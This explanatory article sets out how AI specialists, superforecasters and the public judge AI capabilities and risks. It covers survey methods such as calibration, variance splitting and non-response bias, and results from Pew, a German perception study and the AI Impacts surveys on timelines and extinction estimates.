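# How different professions judge AI capabilities and risk

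## The groups, the judgements and how confidence is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that once needed a human mind, such as writing, programming, translating or reading a medical scan. People who encounter it at work disagree about how capable it is, how fast it will improve and how dangerous it could become. Researchers have surveyed computer scientists about this since at least 2014, and have later included economists, company staff, policy researchers and ordinary citizens. The results are hard to compare because researchers define experts differently, ask different questions and measure confidence in different ways.

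### Who the groups are

An AI specialist is a person whose research or job is AI, but surveys define the group differently. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, point out that most earlier surveys recruited people who had published at the leading AI and computer science conferences. This method misses engineers who build commercial models but don't publish. Their own panel, LEAP, also includes economists and policy researchers, so a LEAP "expert" may not be an AI specialist. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, lists the difficulty of identifying real experts as a common problem with expert panels.

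Superforecasters are generalists from various professions who have a record of accurate forecasts. Most ranked in the top 2% in one year of a US intelligence research agency's forecasting tournament, which mainly covered geopolitical questions. In these studies, "the public" means respondents whom a pollster has picked or weighted to represent the general population.

Each group encounters AI in a different way. Staff at AI companies can use models before release, while academic researchers mostly work from published papers and benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks). Software engineers may use coding tools all day, and they find out within minutes whether the code runs. Economists look for AI's effects in statistics on jobs, output and productivity, which are published late and average over millions of workers. Investors watch revenue and share prices, and lose money if they misread them.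 Journalists see announcements, leaks, interviews and highly visible failures. Doctors, lawyers and officials often get a system only after someone has approved and bought it, and they are held responsible for its mistakes. Much of the public knows AI from free chatbots and the news.

People who say they have tried AI may have used very different products. Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who helped to found OpenAI, made this argument in a post summarised in The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*. He wrote that some people have tried the free version of ChatGPT or its voice mode and remember the silly mistakes, while others pay for the newest models and watch them restructure a whole codebase in an hour. The software developer Willison (2026) added in April 2026 that the voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model, whose answers put its knowledge cutoff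 at April 2024. Someone who tested AI by talking to it could therefore give a fair assessment of a system that was two years out of date.

Karpathy also points out that developers can train a model on whether code passes its tests, but have no such clear signal for good prose. A programmer and an editor who use the same model on the same subscription may therefore both be right when one calls it astonishing and the other calls it mediocre. This is one practitioner's explanation, not a survey finding, but it is a reason to ask respondents what they have used before asking what they think.

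### Five judgements that surveys often mix

"What do you think of AI?" contains at least five questions.

| Judgement | A question that isolates it | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Present capability | Can the best current system fix this software fault without help? | A test today |
| Future capability | In what year will a system be able to do a paralegal's whole job? | Time |
| Effect | If that happens by 2030, how fast will the economy grow? | Time, and a way to separate AI from other causes |
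| Risk of serious harm | How likely is AI to cause a global catastrophe this century? | One outcome can never confirm a small probability |
| Overall value | Will AI do more good than harm? | No fact alone, since the answer depends on what a person values |

Even assessing present capability requires judgement about which tasks represent a job and how reliably AI must succeed at them. Baret, Révai and colleagues describe how the OECD collects expert judgement on AI and skills. They treat the framing of tasks as one of the method's main problems, along with the number of experts and how to combine their answers.

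Respondents confuse capability and effect more easily than any other pair of judgements. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, complain that debates about AI and the economy merge three questions: how far the systems will advance, how that will affect growth and jobs, and what governments should do about it. To separate these questions, they described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked for conditional forecasts, which assume that a stated event happens. They told respondents that the scenarios described capabilities and not adoption, since regulation, social norms or integration problems could limit the use of a system that works. A capability counted only if an AI system could match a human on cost and reliability. Without instructions like these, respondents may differ on whether "AI can do paralegal work" is a claim about software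 or about layoffs.

Someone who expects faster progress in AI capabilities can consistently rate the risk lower. For example, an engineer might think it 90% likely that AI will outperform her at nearly everything by 2030. She also thinks that the companies in charge will be able to switch such systems off, so she puts the chance of catastrophe, given that capability, at 1%. Her colleague gives the same capability only a 20% chance, but he believes nobody could control it and puts the conditional chance of catastrophe at 30%. If both assume that weaker systems pose no such danger, her estimate of the overall risk is 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.9%, and his is 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%, more than six times hers.

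A low number can also come from doubt about capability. *They must be doing it for ulterior reasons* (Hong, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, gave AI doomsday "a 0% chance" in September 2026. That figure alone doesn't show how fast he thinks AI is progressing. TechRadar's *Don't be a doomer* quotes him as saying that no researcher has any reasonable ability to build what he calls "god AI", a system with a full grasp of language, molecules and physics. So his confidence seems to rest partly on doubt about what AI can do, whereas the imaginary engineer's rests on control. A survey that recorded only the risk figure would group them together.

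For overall value, pollsters such as the Pew Research Center ask both AI experts and US adults whether AI's impact on the country will be positive, negative or an equal mix. The answer depends on all the judgements above and on how much the respondent values different outcomes, so two people with identical forecasts for medicine and elections can still give opposite answers.

### What counts as a sign of confidence

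The most direct sign of a person's confidence is the width of the range they give. A forecaster may name the years by which they think a milestone has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of having been reached. They then see a 50% chance that it will arrive between the first and last of those years. *Surveys of Professionals* (Clements, Rich and Tracy, 2022) describes how central-bank surveys of economic forecasters collect full probability distributions as well as single best guesses, which lets researchers measure each person's uncertainty directly.

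Opinion polls seldom go that far, so readers fall back on the share who answer "not sure", which is a much rougher measure of confidence. Respondents may give that answer because they have never thought about the matter, or because they have thought about it for years and find the evidence balanced. The share also depends on whether the questionnaire offers "not sure" as an option.

The spread of answers within a group shows how much its members disagree, not how unsure each of them is. Ten people who are each certain of a different date disagree widely without any of them being in doubt, while ten who all say "2040, give or take twenty years" agree but are very unsure. A headline that experts are "uncertain" could describe either case. A narrow spread also doesn't mean that the group is right. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) compared expert judgements with known outcomes in many fields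 and concluded that agreement among experts does not predict how well their panel performs.

Researchers mainly use two statistics to report a group's answers. The median is the middle answer when the answers are listed in order, and the interquartile range is the span that holds the middle half of them. If five people expect a milestone in 2029, 2031, 2034, 2040 and 2060, the median is 2034 and the interquartile range runs from 2031 to 2040. If the last person changes 2060 to 2100, neither figure moves, but the average rises by eight years, from about 2039 to about 2047. Researchers therefore prefer the median for AI dates, where a few respondents often name a very distant year. However, the median can also hide the views of a convinced minority.

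### Splitting doubt from disagreement

Researchers can divide the total variation in a group's forecasts into a part that comes from each person's own doubt and a part that comes from disagreement between people. The tool is the law of total variance. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the standard deviation is its square root. If $Y$ is the year of the milestone and $I$ is a forecaster picked at random from the group, then

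$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{E}[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid I)] + \operatorname{Var}(\operatorname{E}[Y \mid I]).$$

The term after the equals sign is the average of the forecasters' own variances, and the last term is the variance of their central estimates.

Take two forecasters. One expects the milestone in 2030 and the other in 2040, each with a standard deviation of 5 years.

- Within-person variance: each has a variance of 5² = 25, so the average is 25.
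- Between-person variance: the two central estimates average 2035, and each lies 5 years away, so the average squared distance is also 25.
- Total: 25 + 25 = 50, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 7 years.

Half the spread is doubt and half is disagreement. If the later forecaster moved their estimate to 2050, the between-person part would rise to 100 and disagreement would make up 80% of the total of 125. If the forecasters instead kept their estimates of 2030 and 2040 but doubled their standard deviations to 10 years, the total would also be 125, but 80% of it would be doubt, and the two might disagree only slightly.

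One weakness of the split is that respondents usually give only two or three points of a distribution, so the researcher has to assume a shape for the rest, and the assumed tails can strongly affect the variance. Dates add another problem, because a forecast with a 10% chance that the milestone never arrives has no finite standard deviation. Murphy and colleagues therefore report simpler ranges next to the split. They also warn that a pooled distribution of this kind describes what a group believes and is not necessarily the best forecast its answers could produce, since pooling well-calibrated forecasts can produce a badly calibrated one.

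### Checking confidence against outcomes

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them will happen. Similarly, their 90% ranges should contain the true value nine times in ten.

The Brier score is the squared gap between a stated probability $p$ and the outcome $o$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

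$$\text{Brier score} = (p - o)^2.$$

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way, and a completely certain forecast that turns out wrong scores 1. Researchers average the scores over many questions.

A well-calibrated forecaster can still score poorly. Suppose that seven out of ten events happen. A forecaster who says 70% every time is perfectly calibrated, but her average Brier score is 0.21 (lower is better) because she can't tell which seven will happen. Another forecaster, who says 90% for the seven that happen and 10% for the three that don't, is slightly underconfident, but he averages 0.01 and his forecasts are far more useful.

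The score also rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the chance is $q$ but states $p$, she should expect a score of $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$, which is lowest when $p = q$ and rises as $p$ moves away from $q$ in either direction.

Researchers often score a group's median forecast, as *ForecastBench* (2024), a test that compares AI systems with human forecasters, does for superforecasters and the public. Combined forecasts tend to beat most of the individuals behind them, so a group's score tends to overstate how accurate its typical member is. Scoring is also of little use for the most serious risks. Nobody would be left to score the forecasts if AI caused human extinction. If no catastrophe occurs, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 and a forecast of 10% scores 0.01, a difference that shows very little on a single question.

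### Who answers, and what wording does to them

A survey sets out to describe a population, such as all AI researchers. No complete register of them exists, so the surveyor builds a sampling frame, which is a list of people the survey could reach, and invites all or some of them. If the sample is random and everyone responds, chance error is easy to calculate. With 1,000 answers, a percentage is accurate to within about 3 points 19 times out of 20.

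Surveys almost never get answers from everyone invited, and if those who answer differ from those who don't, the results are distorted by non-response bias. Suppose a surveyor invites 1,000 researchers, half of whom worry about AI. If 20% of the worried and 10% of the rest reply, there will be 100 worried respondents and 50 others. The survey's estimate of the worried share will be 67%, when the true figure is 50%. The usual margin of error, about 8 points here, is too small to cover that gap. Inviting ten times as many people would shrink the margin to about 2 points but leave the estimate at 67%.

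If 90% of the worried researchers and 80% of the others reply instead, the gap in willingness is still ten points, but the survey finds that 53% are worried. A low response rate leaves more room for bias, though it does not prove it. In the survey with 150 replies, the answers alone are compatible with anything from 10% to 95% of the researchers being worried, while 850 replies narrow the range to between 45% and 60%.

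Surveyors try to correct for uneven response rates by weighting, which means counting the answers of under-represented people more heavily. This works for traits they know for everyone they invited, such as age or employer, but it fails to the extent that worry about AI makes people more likely to reply and isn't correlated with any recorded trait.

A framing effect is a change in answers caused by a question's wording rather than its content. A surveyor can detect one by giving two versions of a question to random halves of a sample. Suppose one half is asked for the year by which a milestone has a 50% chance of happening, and the median answer is 2050. The other half, if asked for the chance that it happens by 2050, should then give a median near 50%. If their median is 30%, the wording has shifted the answer. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports one of the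 AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers, lists substantial framing effects as one reason to doubt its forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds anchoring, in which respondents' answers shift toward a number they have just seen.

If economists give a probability in one survey and engineers give a date in another, any difference between their answers may come from their professions, the wording of the questions or who chose to reply. Comparisons between professions are most reliable when every group answers the same question at the same time.

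## Opinion surveys of AI specialists and the public

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, published by Pew Research Center in April 2025, compares the two groups directly. Pew surveyed 5,410 US adults between 12 and 18 August 2024, and between 14 August and 31 October it asked 1,013 AI specialists living in the US many of the same questions. Of the specialists, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public.

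### How the centre found its specialists

There was no register of AI specialists, so the researchers listed everyone who had spoken or published at any of 21 AI conferences in 2023 and 2024. The conferences ranged from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning research conference, to trade events such as the AI Summit New York and academic meetings on fairness and ethics. A "specialist" in this survey may therefore build models, sell them or study their social effects. After removing people who lived abroad, the researchers had 8,377 names and found email addresses for 7,933 of them.

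Pew Research Center's first 600 invitations to those people produced very few completed questionnaires, according to its published methodology. The centre waited for the academic year to start, rewrote the invitation to stress the topic's importance, and began offering a $25 gift card after a trial. In the end, about 13% of the people on the email list answered.

The public survey had a much higher response rate, 91%, but only among members of a standing panel who had already agreed to take surveys. Once people who declined to join the panel or later left it are included, the rate is 3%. The public survey's advantage is that the centre knows the make-up of the US adult population, so it can weight the answers by sex, race, education, party and other traits. Nobody has equivalent figures for AI specialists, and their answers are unweighted. In Pew Research Center's *Why and how we compared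 the public's views of artificial intelligence*, the senior researcher Brian Kennedy says these answers represent only the specialists who replied. The stated margin of error, 3.1 points, accounts only for chance.

### Where the gap is wide and where it closes

| Answer | Specialists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
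| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| AI would drive people around better than a human driver | 51% | 19% |
| Highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their own lives | 57% | 55% |
| Worry more that government will regulate too little than too much | 56% | about 60% |

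The specialists' optimism is mostly about the technology and what people will do with it. They have only slightly more confidence than the public in the institutions that develop and regulate it. Among specialists, 53% have little or no confidence that the US government will regulate AI effectively, compared with 62% of the public. Similarly, 55% of specialists and 59% of the public have little or no confidence in companies' ability to develop AI responsibly. In both groups, 55% are highly concerned about biased decisions.

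The 73% and 23% figures refer to how people will do their work, and someone can expect better work for those who have it while also expecting fewer jobs. The public is more pessimistic than specialists about the total number of jobs, but not about every occupation. About three-quarters of each group expect fewer jobs for cashiers. For truck drivers, 62% of specialists expect fewer jobs, compared with 33% of the public, probably because many more specialists think AI can drive well.

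The Stanford AI Index 2026, an annual review of the field, also reports these answers. In Rossi's (2026) summary of the Index, *When experts and the public see AI differently*, the gap is widest for medical care, school education, jobs and the economy, and narrow for elections, where 11% of specialists and 9% of the public expect a positive effect. For news, the figures are 18% and 10%. Rossi gives the gap on jobs as 30%, but the centre's own figures of 73% and 23% differ by 50 percentage points.

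The 2026 edition of the index reuses the 2024 answers, so it can't show whether the gap lasted into 2026 or reflect anything AI systems have done since October 2024. Public opinion can shift fairly quickly. The share of US adults more concerned than excited about AI rose from about four in ten in 2022 to roughly half in 2023, and was 51% in August 2024.

### Disagreements among the specialists

Pew Research Center found that 63% of male AI specialists expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36% of female specialists. Men were also more optimistic than women among the public, though both shares were lower (22% of men and 12% of women).

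Among specialists, 63% of men, 36% of women and 56% overall were optimistic, which implies that about three-quarters of those who answered were men. With equal numbers of men and women, the overall share would have been about 50%. Sex alone can't explain the gap between specialists and the public, since female specialists were still more optimistic than men in the general population.

Specialists' confidence in companies also varied with where they worked. Among those at universities, 60% had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. Company staff may know more about their employers' precautions, or they may be inclined to think well of their employers, and the survey can't separate these explanations. The two groups held similar views of the government, so academics don't seem to be more distrustful in general.

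### Who says "not sure"

Among the public, 33% were unsure whether AI would help or harm them personally, compared with 9% of specialists. The public was also less sure whether AI or a person would do better at customer service (16% unsure, compared with 4% of specialists). If "not sure" is a sign of low confidence, specialists are much more confident than the public in their judgments about what AI can do and how it will affect them.

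Specialists were more often unsure than the public about regulation. Pew Research Center found that 21% of specialists and 16% of the public were unsure whether the government would go too far or not far enough in regulating AI, so the public doesn't choose "not sure" more often on every question.

Undecided respondents account for very little of the gap in optimism between specialists and the public. Among all respondents, 76% of specialists and 24% of the public expected to benefit personally, a difference of 52 points. Among those who gave a definite answer, the figures were about 84% and 36%, a difference of 48 points, and most members of the public in this group expected harm.

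### Seventy-one scenarios in Germany

A person who answers a question about "AI" may be picturing a chatbot, a cancer scan or a weapon. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, tried to avoid this ambiguity by writing 71 short scenarios, each set within the next ten years. They range from the mundane, such as AI driving cars, to the extreme, such as AI destroying humanity. A peer-reviewed version came out in April 2026 as *Charting the AI perception gap*.

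Each respondent rated 15 randomly chosen scenarios on six-point scales for how likely the development was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and how positive or negative it would be overall. The preprint converts the answers to a scale from −100 to +100. It omits ratings of harm to society because they correlated so strongly with those of personal risk.

The public sample was 1,100 people in Germany, recruited through a commercial panel to resemble the population. The 119 specialists were academics, most of whom lived in Germany. Brauner and colleagues contacted about 450 researchers, some from their own professional networks, and asked them to forward the invitation. Anyone with more than a year's experience and at least basic knowledge of AI qualified as a specialist, and 62 of the 119 rated themselves below "expert". The public answered in German and the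 academics in English, so wording could explain some of the differences. The preprint first appeared in December 2024, so the fieldwork was probably finished by then.

| Average rating, −100 to +100 | Academics | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood within ten years | +25.2 | +12.7 |
| Personal risk | +19.3 | +34.7 |
| Benefit | +15.3 | −5.2 |
| Overall value | −4.0 | −19.7 |

The academics' average rating was slightly negative, whereas a majority of US specialists expected a positive effect. This may be because the list contains many developments that almost nobody would want. A different list would change the average, so the differences between the groups are more informative than the scores.

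### How each group weighs risk against benefit

To find out how people get from risks and benefits to an overall verdict, the researchers fitted a regression for each group, which is an equation that predicts one rating from others. If $V$ is a person's average rating for overall value, $R$ for risk and $B$ for benefit, the results on the same scale are

$$V_{\text{academics}} = -10.1 - 0.195R + 0.623B$$

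$$V_{\text{public}} = -3.6 - 0.361R + 0.703B.$$

A ten-point increase in perceived risk lowers the predicted overall judgment of AI by about 2 points among academics and about 3.6 points among the public. Perceived benefit affects that judgment more than perceived risk does in both groups, roughly three times as much among academics and twice as much among the public. Brauner and colleagues present this difference in weighting as a second divide, in addition to the groups' different ratings, and suggest that familiarity with AI may lead people to give risks less weight.

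However, the different weights explain almost none of the average gap in overall value. Suppose an academic saw as much risk and as little benefit as the average member of the public did. Putting those averages into the academics' equation gives

$$-10.1 - 0.195 \times 34.7 + 0.623 \times (-5.2) \approx -20.1.$$

The public's actual average was −19.7, so an academic with the public's view of the risks and benefits would reach nearly the same verdict. The groups differ on average mainly because they see different risks and benefits, and much less because they weigh them differently.

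Even this result is limited, because the equations partly predict a judgement from a very similar one. Calling a development "useful" is close to calling it "positive", and among the public the two ratings have a correlation of 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect match.

### Where the two rankings agree

The academics and the public ranked the 71 scenarios similarly. Their average ratings correlated at 0.86 for overall value and 0.73 for likelihood. Both groups thought it likely that AI would drive cars and supervise people's private lives, and both strongly disliked the idea of such supervision. They also rated the likelihood of AI dividing society almost the same (+44 for academics and +42 for the public).

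Some of the widest gaps between the academics' and the public's likelihood ratings were over extinction, loneliness and loss of control. The average rating for AI destroying humanity within ten years was −76 among academics and −20 among the public. The public thought AI was more likely than not to lead to personal loneliness (+26) and to escape human control (+18), while the academics rated both less likely than not (−22 and −24).

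The academics considered it more likely than the public did that AI would destroy many jobs (+57 versus +46), but they rated that outcome as roughly neutral (+3), while the public disliked it (−34). In the US survey, by contrast, specialists were less likely than the public to expect fewer jobs. The two surveys used different samples and asked different questions, since AI could destroy many jobs without reducing the total if new ones replaced them.

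The results for single scenarios are less reliable than the overall pattern. With 119 academics each rating 15 of 71 scenarios, about 25 of them judged any given one, and chance alone could shift such an average by roughly 20 points. The typical respondent finished in under ten minutes, or less than eight seconds per rating. Both groups rated AI supervising their private lives as a higher personal risk than AI destroying humanity, which makes little sense as a ranking of harm. Perhaps they rated extinction lower because they thought it unlikely. Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that their method captures emotional reactions more than considered judgements.

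### Whether people who know less are more willing to use AI

The natural reading of these results is that people who know more about AI become more enthusiastic about it. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, asked four groups whether people who know more about AI want to use it more, and between 64% and 74% of each group said yes. All 36 executives they surveyed at a large European insurer said they would aim AI products at better-informed customers.

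The researchers mostly found the opposite in their own seven studies. They measured AI literacy, meaning factual knowledge of AI, with multiple-choice tests in six of the studies, and compared it with receptivity, a person's inclination to use AI or have it used around them.

In one study, 234 undergraduates rated how far they would rely on a chatbot for four writing assignments, from not using it at all (1) to handing in its text unchanged (5). Students who answered ten more questions correctly on a 25-question knowledge test rated their reliance about half a point lower. In another study, 401 online respondents reported how often they had used various AI tools over the previous six months, and those with less knowledge had used them more. A comparison of 27 countries showed the same pattern, using data on attitudes that the pollster Ipsos collected in November and December 2021. The link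 weakened but didn't disappear after the researchers adjusted for each country's level of development. Most of the remaining fieldwork probably dates from 2023 and early 2024, because the researchers used GPT-4 to help write one of the knowledge tests and the journal received the paper in May 2024.

Tully and colleagues argue that AI seems magical to people who don't know how it works, and that their awe makes them want to use it, but only for tasks that seem to need a human quality, such as a sense of humour. To test this, they gave different people different kinds of task. People who knew less about AI had a stronger preference for it over a person when the task seemed to need human qualities, while people who knew more had the stronger preference when it didn't, as with calculation. This reversal supports the theory better than the questionnaires on magic and awe, which show only that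 people who scored lower on AI knowledge tended to report those feelings. But the researchers didn't vary how much people knew about AI, so some unmeasured trait could explain both their knowledge and their willingness to use it.

How does this fit with the enthusiasm of conference speakers? A study of 1,000 online respondents supplies part of the answer, because it measured several attitudes at once. Compared with people who got 8 of 17 test questions right, those who got 16 right scored, on seven-point scales:

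- about 0.6 points higher on how capable they thought AI was
- about 0.7 points lower on fear of its effect on humanity
- about 0.3 points lower on receptivity to AI products.

The first two results match the gap between US specialists and the public. People who know little about AI can fear it and doubt its abilities, yet still be willing to have it write their essays. The American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025) cautions that marketing AI as "magic" may lead consumers to overestimate it. That could well happen, but in this study the less knowledgeable respondents rated AI as less capable.

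The fit is only partial. That study's measure of receptivity included agreement that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, and in the 27-country comparison, people in countries with less AI expertise agreed with this more often. In the US result, specialists were more optimistic than the public. The difference may arise because a high score on a consumer quiz is very different from a career in AI. People choose such careers partly because they like the technology, and then earn a living from it, so specialists may be enthusiastic for reasons that have little to do with what they know.

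Other research on knowledge and attitudes is also mixed. Brauner and colleagues cite studies in which people with more technical competence trusted AI more, and a 2024 study in which people who knew more about ChatGPT considered AI riskier.

### Why enthusiasm doesn't show who is right

Some of these answers don't conflict, because respondents are predicting how AI will affect their own lives. The 76% of specialists who expect AI to benefit them and the 43% of the public who expect it to harm them may both be right. An engineer with scarce skills and a cashier could agree on every fact about AI and still give opposite answers. Answers about the whole country also depend on what each respondent values.

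Specialists are most credible about what AI systems can do. Crash records can help show whether AI drives better than a person, for example, and people who follow the research should have an advantage in judging this. They have no such obvious advantage in predicting how employers, voters or courts will respond to AI, and those responses will largely determine whether its effect is good.

The choice of specialists also changes the result. *Comparing general public views with expert opinions*, from the Imagining the Digital Future research centre at Elon University in the US, found that technology experts were gloomier than the public on several subjects. Of the experts, 70% expected AI's effect on wealth inequality to be more negative than positive, against 37% of the public. For politics and elections, the figures were 67% and 51%. Among the main concerns that both groups listed, employment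 was the only one on which the experts were clearly less worried (43% against 55%).

A record of accurate forecasts would be better evidence than enthusiasm. Brauner and colleagues cite research from 2021 which found that experts were usually only slightly more accurate than laypeople at predicting future developments.

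## Surveys of AI researchers on timelines and extinction

Pew Research Center asked specialists whether AI would be good for the country. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, asks them to estimate the year when machines will outperform people and the probability that advanced AI will end in catastrophe. It has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times since 2016 and has kept nearly all the questions the same, so the answers also show how researchers' views have changed.

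### Four rounds since 2016

AI Impacts surveys every author it can reach from leading AI venues. The first two rounds covered the conferences NeurIPS and ICML, and rounds since 2023 have added three more conferences and a journal. For the fourth round, it sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site. AI Impacts received 2,052 responses and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. It ran the survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, until September 2026.

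The last two columns below give the year by which the respondents' pooled forecast reaches a 50% chance.

| Fieldwork | Answers analysed | Response rate | Machines can do every task | Machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

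To produce one of these dates, the survey team asks each respondent for three points on a probability curve. Some respondents name the years by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of such machines, and others give their probabilities for three set years. The team then fits a smooth curve to each person's points, averages the curves and finds the year in which the average reaches 50%. The 2047 date in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) combines 1,714 sets of answers this way, so it isn't the median respondent's own date. The averaged curve spreads the probability over many years, with a 10% chance of such machines by 2027 and a 50% chance that they would come after 2047 or never.

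The forecast date for tasks hardly changed between 2016 and 2022. It then moved 13 years earlier in the 14 months before the third round, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, and another five years earlier over the next 14 months.

### Tasks and occupations

AI Impacts splits its respondents at random into two groups. It asks one group when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the other when machines will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. It tells both groups to think about what is feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it.

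AI researchers expect machines to beat people at every task decades before they can take over every occupation. But occupations consist of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should also be able to take over every occupation. In December 2024, the predicted dates were 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations, a gap of 56 years. The gap was 77 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023.

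Because AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, the gap is a framing effect. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on the 2023 round, identifies two differences besides the definitions. Only the task question tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. The occupation group also forecasts when AI will be able to do several particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, before answering the question about all jobs. After thinking about a surgeon's work, respondents may find it harder to imagine every job becoming automatable. Thinking about real workplaces may also lead them to forecast adoption, despite the instruction to consider feasibility. The researchers don't know how much of the gap each of these factors explains.

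AI researchers evidently don't have a fixed date in mind when they answer a survey. In the fourth round, the choice between asking about "tasks" and "occupations" changed the answer by 56 years, while developments in AI since the third round changed the task date by five. The choice of question can even change the direction of a trend. Between 2016 and 2022, the task date moved one year earlier and the occupation date moved 26 years later, so a reader who followed only the occupation date would have concluded that researchers had become much more doubtful.

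Both dates have moved earlier in every round since 2022, so the direction of the recent change is far more trustworthy than either year. Quoting 2042 alone leaves out the later of the two answers. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the 2023 data, recommends combining the two questions and showing the range that covers the middle half of individual forecasts. That seems right, though a combined date is a compromise between two inconsistent answers, not a better measurement. Other panels use other definitions and give further dates. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median of 2050 for AGI among LEAP's experts.

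### What researchers say about extinction

Every respondent gets two kinds of question about the worst outcomes. One asks how likely the long-run effect of machines that can do every task is to be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The other asks for the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and comes in three versions that AI Impacts hands out at random:

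- a general version, about future AI advances, with no time limit
- the same question limited to the next 100 years
- a version about human inability to control future advanced AI systems.

In 2023 the median estimate was 10% on the version about control and 5% on the others. The means were much higher, at 16.2% for the general version and, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), 14.4% for the next 100 years. *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* (Felton, 2024) mistakenly reported the 5% median as a mean. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reanalyzed the 1,321 answers to the general version and found that the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%, so the 5% median reflects few researchers' opinions. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters' and specialists' estimates also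 differed by roughly a factor of ten.

Wording affected the answers here as well. The group asked about extinction or disempowerment from losing control of AI gave a higher median probability than the group asked about the same outcomes from AI in general, even though one cause can't be more likely than all causes combined. Perhaps naming a mechanism makes a disaster easier to imagine. The share of respondents who gave 10% or more ranged from 38% on the "extremely bad" question to 51% on the question about control.

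In the fourth round, the median on the general version doubled to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Most people answer such questions in round numbers, and 10% is the next common answer above 5%, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half the respondents give 10% or more. At least 41% had already done so in 2023, so a shift of fewer than one in ten respondents was enough to double the median. Across all three versions in the fourth round, 51% gave 10% or more and 26% gave at least 25%, as Portfolio reports.

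Optimism and pessimism overlap in these answers. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Of the respondents who thought bad outcomes were more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

Day to day, most AI researchers worry more about other problems than about extinction. When AI Impacts asked in December 2024 which scenarios for the next 30 years deserved substantial or extreme concern, 83% chose false information such as deepfakes, 77% chose large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and 46% chose powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also mentions a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. This doesn't contradict the 10% median, because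 researchers can believe there is a real chance of extinction and still name something else as their main concern.

### Objections to the extinction figures

Non-response could bias the results. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argued that many AI researchers aren't concerned about the risks, may never have opened the survey, and would have answered differently from those who did. The response rate has since fallen from 15% to 10%, which strengthens the objection.

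Grace responds to the concern that the survey attracted researchers already worried about AI risk in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, and AI Impacts paid respondents $50 to give people without strong views a reason to take part. About 95% of those who answered any questions reached the end, so very few quit when they saw the word "extinction". Only about 10% said they had been particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, which limits the share of committed safety researchers in the sample.

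Her best evidence is that respondents who had thought about that subject only a little or very little also gave a median of 5%. People with a cause to promote therefore didn't create the 2023 result. However, this test only excludes enthusiasts who replied, and doesn't account for people who deleted the email because they found the topic silly.

How many such people would it take to change the result? From a tiny informal poll, Grace guesses that opinions of this kind might account for about 10% of non-respondents, though she doubts that the figure is so high. With a 15% response rate, they would make up 0.85 × 0.10, or 8.5%, of everyone invited. Suppose that all of them would have answered 0% and that the other non-respondents resemble those who replied. The true median would then be the answer that now sits at about the 45th percentile of the survey, because

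$$\frac{0.50 - 0.085}{1 - 0.085} \approx 0.45.$$

According to the FAQ, the answer at the 45th percentile in 2023 was still 5%. The median would therefore stay at 5% if non-response had shifted it by five percentile points, but it would fall if, say, half of the people who ignored the email thought the risk was zero. Nobody has measured what those people think, and Grace suggests that one way to find out would be to pay some researchers far more than $50 to take part.

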